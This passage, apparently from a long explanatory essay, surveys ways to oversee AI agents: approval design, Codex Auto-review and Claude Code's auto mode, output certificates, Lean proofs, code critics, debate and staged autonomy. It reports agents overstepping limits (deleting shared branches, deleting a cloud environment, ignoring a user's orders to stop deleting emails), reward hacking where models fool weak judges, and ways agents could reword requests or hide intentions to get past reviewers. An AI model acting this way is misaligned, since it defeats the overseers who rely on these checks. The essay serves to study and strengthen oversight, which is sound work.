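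They break these conditions down into seven properties. Besides independence from the agent, exact binding and single use, an approval needs a display written by trusted software, a record that outsiders can verify, firm limits on any standing permission, and protection against a flood of requests. In one of their tests, fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted an email when they read the agent's description, which left out a recipient, and all refused it when trusted software listed the real recipients.

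Current tools often lack these properties. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building agents. In four of the eight where they could measure binding, another party or program could change the action after approval. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of requests in a run, and by their reading none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. A careful team can close several of these gaps with its own code, and the audit did not cover Codex or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Still, the missing records weaken the accountability argument in practice, because a company that cannot prove what its employee approved will struggle to establish what the employee is responsible for.

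### Why a second model might do the reviewing

Approvals take up people's attention, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what users do when Codex stops for approval too often. Some turn off the sandbox, some approve commands without fully understanding them, and others write very broad rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

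A second model can take over most of these decisions. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The second model approved 713 of those and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so users had to step in three times instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

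Whether this is a good trade depends on how many bad actions the reviewer catches. Take the clean-up script on the live database, with B = 10, L = 1,000 and a 0.05 chance that the script is bad. Asking a user who always answers correctly had an expected gain of 8.5. Suppose a model reviewer costs only 0.01 per request and lets every good action through, but catches only a fraction r of the bad ones. The expected gain is then

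(1 − q)B − q(1 − r)L − c = 9.49 − 50(1 − r).

At r = 0.9 the gain is 4.49, which is worse than asking the perfect user but far better than running the script without review. At r = 0.8 the gain is −0.51, so the company would do better not to run the script. Real users miss things too, so a fair comparison needs a value of r for them.

### How Auto-review works in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It replaces the user as the reviewer of actions that would cross the sandbox's limits, but it doesn't change those limits. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to repair a website and goes to lunch. Codex edits files and runs tests in the project folder without review. It then needs to download a package, but the sandbox blocks network access, so Codex requests approval for that exact command and waits.

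OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the request and a shortened transcript of the session, which typically includes the programmer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts if doing so changes nothing, but it rarely does.

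The reviewer weighs what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The standard policy is to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, making lasting changes that weaken security, or causing irreversible damage. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer may approve a somewhat risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Companies and individual users can adapt the policy.

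If the reviewer approves the download, the command runs. Suppose Codex next asks to upload the website's logs to an outside debugging service, and the reviewer denies this because the logs contain customers' addresses. Codex receives that reason and an instruction not to work around the denial. It may continue only in a materially safer way, perhaps by examining the logs on the programmer's own machine. Otherwise, it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials.

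An agent with unlimited attempts could keep rewording a request until the reviewer let it through. Codex therefore ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. When the programmer returns from lunch, she can approve one recently denied action for a single retry. Her approval covers only that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes her approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

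### How Claude Code's auto mode differs

Auto mode has the same basic structure, and by November 2026 it was the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal. Claude Code first applies any rules the user or company has written. It then allows most reading and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

Anthropic's reviewer, a classifier, receives less information than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An agent's explanations might otherwise mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, and so could text from a web page. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became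 worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted.

Because the classifier doesn't see this material, it can't tell whether an agent that asks to cancel "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since started to supply some facts separately. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, ordinary software checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

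The classifier also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was hard to reverse.

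Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into four levels. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says. Soft rules block an action unless a written exception or a specific request from the user allows it. For example, a request to clean up a project does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code. The user has to name the force-push and the branch, and that permission normally covers one action.

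The main hard rule stops agents from sending a company's code or secrets to outsiders. No approval can override it within auto mode, but users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A company that wants a limit to hold in every mode needs a deny rule, which ordinary software applies before the action reaches the classifier. Soft rules are weaker than they may look to an employer, because a developer can add an exception that cancels a soft rule the company wrote.

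After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

### Why the two roles are separate

Trębacz and colleagues reject having an agent review its own actions because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, and OpenAI can test and improve it more easily. However, the separation is only partial because both roles go to Codex agents, and two similar models may well make similar mistakes.

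Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and its developers do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also say that nobody should rely on it against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Bhattarai and Vu, who do not use language models to decide which actions are allowed, could fairly cite these warnings in support of their design. But Auto-review works on top of a sandbox, so a mistaken denial wastes some time and a mistaken approval releases only one action, while the sandbox still limits everything else.

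A model reviewer cannot give permission as a principal can. It can only judge whether the principal has already given it, and Anthropic's early results suggest that this is the hard part. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took one user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, as consent to a force-push. The user would have known what they meant. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

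### Many approved steps, one unapproved outcome

A reviewer who judges every request correctly may still miss their combined effect. Suppose a manager's agent asks her for permission to share a project folder with an outside designer, and she agrees. An hour later it asks to gather all the project's documents in that folder, and she agrees again. One of the documents is a budget that lists everybody's pay, and the designer can now read it. Each approval was reasonable and covered an exact action, but the manager would not have agreed to let the designer see the budget.

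In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) objects that under most current oversight, people state what they want as a task and software checks individual operations, but harm appears in the outcome. A log might record 47 approvals without showing what they lead to. Drawing on the legal scholar Noam Kolt, Huang argues that the further a person's decision is from the final result, the harder it is to say that the person authorised that result. He also criticises Article 14 for requiring effective oversight without specifying whether people should oversee operations or outcomes.

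A model reviewer with a transcript of the session might connect the two requests about the folder. But if the folder is also the agent's working folder, the reviewer in Codex or Claude Code would normally not check a file move within it. Anthropic has a partial remedy for agents that hand tasks to helper agents. After a helper has finished and its actions have already run, the classifier reviews its work and attaches a warning to the helper's report if it finds something wrong.

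One of Huang's examples is a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*, whose account GeekWire relays, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the outage to user error (a role with the wrong permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

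The outage is a poor example of approvals leading to a result nobody wanted. According to Futurism, Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person. The missing approval concerned a single drastic step that a colleague would probably have questioned. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, as supporters of human approval would recommend.

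The case is more useful as evidence about accountability. Amazon calls the outage a user's error, while the *Financial Times*'s sources describe a decision by the agent, and both can be true. A similar dispute followed some later incidents. According to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it. If a named engineer had approved the deletion in December, it would be harder to dispute who decided on it.

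### Approving plans and outcomes

Huang proposes that people approve the result they want before the agent starts. Some programming tools already ask users to agree on a description of the finished software before the agent writes any code. In Claude Code's plan mode, users instead approve a course of action. The agent studies the project and writes a plan but does not normally edit the code. The user can change the plan, send it back, or approve it. Users who approve it can then review the edits one by one or leave later actions to auto mode. People seem to take plans more seriously than single requests, since they reject 39 per cent of plans and only 3 per cent of permission prompts. A plan might also have helped the manager notice the budget, because she would have seen both steps together.

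Approving a plan conflicts with the rule that an approval should cover one exact effect. UT Austin's lecture lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it. A plan to "tidy the customer database" might lead to a hundred deletions that nobody has seen. But a user can approve a plan and still require exact approval for the steps that matter most. The lecture suggests letting agents read files and make reversible local edits automatically. It suggests requiring exact human approval before they send emails or publish grades, and two people or an emergency procedure before they delete data.

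A description of the outcome can also leave out what happens along the way. If Amazon's engineers had approved the outcome "the service works correctly", deleting and rebuilding the environment would have achieved it after 13 hours. They would have needed to add that the service must stay up throughout, which is a limit on the agent's actions.

The agent must also retain any such condition. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, which is almost exactly Emily's request. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages and ignored her orders to stop. Claude Code's classifier enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so it can lose one when the software shortens a long session.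 Anthropic advises users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

Huang also cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should not hand over a task unless software can verify its outcome. He concludes that anyone who cannot formally specify the outcome has granted the agent a licence, and that the question is then who is responsible for what the agent does. The proposal would suit a programmer who can test whether a function returns the right values, but it would rule out much of what people now ask agents to do. It would exclude Emily's request, for example, because no program can verify which emails she can spare.

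## The view that trust should come from checking the work

The sales manager could have approved every step her agent took and still have ordered too much stock. People who put output checks first use cases like this to argue that anyone who relies on an agent's work needs evidence about the work itself, because even a tightly controlled agent can give a wrong answer. They don't object to sandboxes or approvals.

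Checking an output is only worthwhile if it takes less time than doing the job again. Suppose the manager would need 60 minutes to work out the total herself, and the agent gets it wrong one time in twenty. If a reliable check takes 10 minutes and she redoes whatever fails, she spends 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 minutes on average. If the check takes 55 minutes, she spends 58, and the agent saves her only two minutes. The view therefore depends on checking being faster than producing, which is plainly true of some work but much less certain for the rest.

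### Results that carry their own evidence

Suppose an agent reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. It also gives the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, which lets anyone confirm the answer in three steps.

1. 252 is 14 × 18 and 198 is 11 × 18, so 18 divides both numbers.
2. 4 × 252 is 1,008 and 5 × 198 is 990, so the equation holds.
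3. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 1,008 and 990, and therefore divides their difference, 18. No common divisor can be larger than 18.

The reader doesn't need to trust the agent. Even if it had guessed or tried to deceive, the three steps would still prove the answer, because a wrong answer can't pass them. If the agent had claimed 36, the first step would fail, because 36 does not divide 198. If it had claimed 9, it could not have supplied a valid equation, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

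Computer scientists call this kind of extra evidence a certificate. Checking it saves little work here, since a computer can also find a greatest common divisor quickly. Checking saves more work with a school timetable. Finding one that suits every teacher, class and room can take a very long search, but a single pass through the finished timetable will confirm that nobody has to be in two places at once. If the agent reports that no timetable is possible, however, it may have no short evidence to offer.

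A certificate also covers only the question the agent actually answered. Suppose the principal's note had 189 and the agent misread it as 198. The equation would still be correct, but the agent's answer would be wrong, because the greatest common divisor of 252 and 189 is 63.

Agents can also provide some evidence for ordinary office work. The sales agent could attach a list of every order number and amount behind its total, and a short program could confirm that the amounts add up and that no order number appears twice. This check would have caught the northern region's second entry, but it would not reveal an order that a clerk forgot to enter.

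Engineers have previously moved from trusting a producer to checking its results. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) compare coding agents to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Once compilers produced more instructions than people could read, engineers turned to correctness proofs, standard test suites and, from 1998, translation validation, which checks each translation separately. A faulty compiler does no harm if the check rejects its faulty translations. Ferris and Bonilla warn that the comparison has limits, because a coding agent also has to guess what its user wants and may change its own tests.

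### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. If an agent submits a hundred bad proofs and one good one, the kernel will accept only the good one. The same method works for software if somebody can write down what the program should do.

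The kernel, like Anderson's reference monitor, is supposed to be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Readers still have to look at what a proof assumes. Lean lets authors leave gaps with a placeholder and add their own axioms, but it warns about the gaps and can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that finds greatest common divisors, along with a proof that the result always divides both inputs. A program that always returns 1 satisfies that statement, and Lean will accept the proof. The statement should also have required that every common divisor of the inputs divides the result.

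Other mistakes are harder to spot. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them, so a mathematician who expects −2 may state a different theorem from the one they intended. Any statement about all natural numbers below zero is true, because there are no such numbers.

Even so, the reader has much less to check. A three-line statement can have a proof of several thousand lines, and a human needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. That reader needs to know both the subject and Lean. It also helps if the principal writes the statement, or at least approves it before the agent starts the proof, because the agent then can't make the task easier by weakening the statement.

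Simple fixed checks have the same limitation. *VReAct*, a pilot study by Afoud and Wu (2026), added such checks to a question-answering agent built on a small model. One check tested whether the agent's answer appeared anywhere in the material it had retrieved. Without checks, the agents answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. With checks and no separate planning stage, they answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot had only 47 runs, so the size of the improvement means little. Afoud and Wu point out that a fixed check misses any error its condition doesn't cover. The check on retrieved material, for example, would pass a wrong name that appeared in the retrieved pages.

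### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most software has no complete statement of what it should do, so programmers have traditionally relied on a colleague to read each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. Agents now produce more code than colleagues can read carefully. One alternative is to train a model, called a critic, to find faults in others' work.

OpenAI described such a critic in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025). According to the paper, most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In tests, this access helped a model catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

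The reviewer should comment only when the comment is likely to be worth a programmer's time. Trębacz and colleagues express its value as

P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F.

Here S is the loss that a correct comment prevents, V is the effort of having a person verify the comment, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to repair later, verifying the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an even chance of being correct is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At a probability of 0.2 it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1, so the reviewer should not make it. Even a comment that is certain to be correct may not be worth making. Fixing a typo in somebody's private notes might save 2 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes spent verifying the comment.

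This is why OpenAI favours precision over recall. Precision is the share of comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. Suppose a month's changes contain 100 serious bugs. A sensitive reviewer flags 90 of them and raises 410 false alarms, so its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 18 per cent. A selective reviewer flags 60 and raises 20 false alarms, so its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. If engineers get tired of the sensitive reviewer and read only half its comments, they will see about 45 of the bugs, fewer than the 60 that the selective reviewer flags. Trębacz and colleagues note more generally that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, even if it is technically sound.

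### Why OpenAI does not ship the verifier it trains with

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code. A false alarm during training doesn't take up an engineer's time, as it would in daily use, so the verifier can be oversensitive to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use has to work out what the programmer meant from incomplete descriptions and conventions that differ between projects.

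Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both training and review might do both jobs badly. A model trained against a verifier can learn to satisfy it in ways that make later review harder, for example by writing overcautious or stylised code. Another reason to use separate verifiers applies to output checks in general. If an agent was trained to satisfy a particular check, passing it is weaker evidence of good work than passing a check the agent has never encountered.

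The separation at OpenAI is incomplete, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own review. It has no direct way to measure this, so it compares how often review comments prove useful on AI-written and human-written changes.

### What the reviewer's figures mean

The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 per cent lead the author to change the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on pull requests written by people. One pull request can receive several comments, so multiplying the 36 and 46 per cent figures would not give the share of pull requests that needed repair.

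These are good figures for a tool that engineers are free to ignore, and they suggest that much AI-written code benefits from review. They are less useful for deciding when to rely on the code. An engineer may change something to satisfy a mistaken comment, or leave a real bug unfixed. More importantly, nobody knows how many serious bugs remain in the 64 per cent of pull requests that received no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk for this reason and ask teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

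Monperrus (2026) would go further than OpenAI. In *The End of Code Review*, he argues that when human review of AI-written code is mandatory, people approve the code without real scrutiny because it looks right, the tests pass and a careful review would take too long. He would let agents review routine changes and save human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a named person to answer for the code. The paper collects existing evidence and reports no new experiment. He is probably right that hurried approvals provide little assurance, but that doesn't show that review by a second model provides enough.

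The main difficulty, which Monperrus discusses, is that the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious bug in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred. If they are copies of one model with identical weaknesses, the second catches nothing the first missed, and one in ten still gets through. Monperrus proposes using several reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree.

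More reviewers also means more software that can fail. Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She could not read the code, so she depended on tests, monitors and reviewing agents, and several of them misled her. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without warning anyone. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks never start and 88 of the other 90 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98 per cent, although only 88 of the 100 checks are known to have passed.

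Her remedy was to recreate a failure and see whether the test caught it. This is a sensible habit for anyone who relies on automated checks, though a single case can't show how much it helped.

### Whether checking is really cheaper than producing

Trębacz and colleagues give a plausible reason why checking code should take less effort than writing it. Writing a correct change may require searching through many possible designs, but one well-chosen input can show that a change is wrong. They tested this on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computing effort that went into writing the code.

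However, the test contained only bugs that people had already recognised, so it can't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that everyone has missed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as its budget shrank. If AI-written code is harder to check, the advantage may be smallest for the work that most needs checking.

It is also much easier to show that work is wrong than to show that it is right, since a single failing input is enough to prove an error but ruling out errors may require checking everything. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a complication in experiments at Google DeepMind, where a model judged whether final answers to mathematics problems were correct. A solution with a flawed step may still end in the right answer, so a judge that spots the flaw then has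 to solve the problem independently, which makes checking the answer as much work as producing it.

### Debate

Somebody still has to decide whether a critic's comment is right. In debate, the producer of the work can answer the critic. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not judge on their own.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models through debate. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model has a reason to find the other's mistakes. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, in which case the models should learn to win by answering honestly.

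Suppose one model, Alice, defends the €4.2 million sales total. An opposing model, Bob, replies that the northern region is in both spreadsheets, and names a row in each that records the same order. The manager only has to look at those two rows to check Bob's example, without recomputing the total or knowing how the agent reached it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example. Alice submits a large code change, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code), and Alice cites its documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The dispute, which began over a large code change, is now about one version number that a person can look up.

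In theory, a judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), includes a procedure called cross-examination. In a computation made of many small steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one, Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the list or points to one step where the result does not follow from its two input bits. If he points to a step, the judge checks only that one.

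If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one result on her list must be wrong. Consider the earliest. The two bits that went into it are correct, so the wrong result can't follow from them, and Bob can point to it. If every result is correct, he has nothing to point to. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to find the step Bob means, plus one bit for its result and two for its inputs, or

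log₂ s + 3

bits in all. With 1,048,576 steps, that comes to 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a debate of manageable length can settle a question, the judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. This strongly supports the idea that judging work can take less effort than producing it. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges the bits. Most of the later research tests what happens without those assumptions.

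### Arguments too tangled to judge

Bob can win the cross-examination only if he can find the bad step. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 smaller claims, each of which would take years to check. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one of the smaller claims is too, without knowing which. If only one is false and he picks at random, he has a one in a hundred chance of finding it. The judge sees that Alice has a detailed argument and that Bob can't say what is wrong with it.

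Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so demanding that she reveal it won't help. Such tangled arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

One reply, called doubly-efficient debate, requires Alice to write out her full argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. But Alice has to write a great deal. For a code change, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

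Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem because Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice has tangled her argument so thoroughly that neither of them can find the flaw, Bob can assign low probabilities to her smaller claims, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

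The drawback is that an honest Alice can lose too. Suppose her argument needs all of 100 independent claims to be true. If Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.99, the whole argument has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If he gives each 0.999, the figure is about 0.90. The outcome of the debate then depends on a difference that hardly anyone could defend for a single claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on such small changes. Five independent tests of a program could provide a stable argument. If each has a 0.8 chance of exposing a fault, a faulty program passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, and the result barely changes if 0.8 should have been 0.79.

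An honest Bob can still win, on average, against a false argument that is unstable. The method therefore errs by rejecting some true claims, which is safer than relying on false ones. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the method by training two copies of a small language model to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges with no useful content, and did not learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in training. They may be right, but their models had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models that can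 follow the rules would behave.

### Debates with human judges

For most of its history, debate had mixed results. In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In later experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when everyone had the same information.

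The largest recent test with people is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave 507 participants pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, one true and one false. In the main condition, people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

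The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, partly because the study deliberately included people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. A debate that only confused everyone would also have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent, so only the last seven or eight points of the gain are evidence that the debate helped. Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues combined individual answers and gave confident people more weight.

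Neither figure would be high enough for the sales manager, who needed less than a one in a hundred chance of a wrong total. But debate can be useful in training. A judge that is right somewhat more often than wrong can improve a model over thousands of examples, as long as the model doesn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive style can influence human judges. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches to include devices such as jargon, padding or faulty logic. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the devices had a clear effect by itself.

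The experiment probably overstates the problem in two ways. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the new wording or point out a fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training could produce more effective tricks than the ones the researchers wrote into their instructions.

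### Debates with weaker models as judges

People can't judge millions of training examples, so developers would often need a model to judge them instead. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. When they gave the judges no beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be due to chance.

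*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution unopposed. The judge's score gave equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

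For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. This pattern is promising but tentative, because the study tested only five pairings. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds a mathematics setting and reports that the judge also needs a certain level of ability.

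Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is useful for a company that wants to check an agent's code or answers before using them, because one independent critique costs much less than a full debate.

### Debate as a way of training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as its inventors intended it to be used. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the basic version, Alice wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

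Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without him and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the right answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. The later decline matters more than the small difference at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

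In early runs without a word limit, Bob, the critic, won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, the critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way.

It is still unclear whether the critic also needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training in 2026 by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and favouring the ones a weak judge liked best. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this and also helped on problems that asked for Lean proofs. Favouring the most effective critiques had no detectable further benefit.

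Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions probably puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, and a fixed critic may be good enough until Alice learns to get past it.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the right answers. He learned to say whether Alice's solution was correct, but improved only slowly when his job was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. The experiment used mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble separating sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions without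 such answers.

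## The view that good work should earn wider permission

When the sales manager checks a total, she learns whether the agent got that one right. If she records the results, after a few months she also knows how often it gets totals right, and she can use that record to decide what it may do without asking her. Employers do much the same with new staff. A new buyer may need a signature on every order for the first month, then place orders that a manager reviews each Friday, and eventually order freely while the manager reads an occasional invoice. Staged autonomy applies this practice to agents, with people checking everything at first and less as good results accumulate.

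The main argument for this view is that applying the rule for when an action is worth the risk requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to act badly, and checked past work is the most direct evidence for that estimate. An overseer who ignores this record has to check the thousandth routine request as carefully as the first.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that agents like Codex should one day have "the same level of permissions as employees". They say this is not possible today, though a footnote adds that it might be as soon as late 2026. In addition to doing good work, the agents would need common sense and resistance to outside attacks.

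### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying staged autonomy on patients. In a pilot that runs until October 2027, adults in the state can get a first prescription for acne from an AI system made by Nolla Health, without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system uses photos of the patient's face and structured medical data to pick from a fixed set of treatments that go on the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

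1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample each week.

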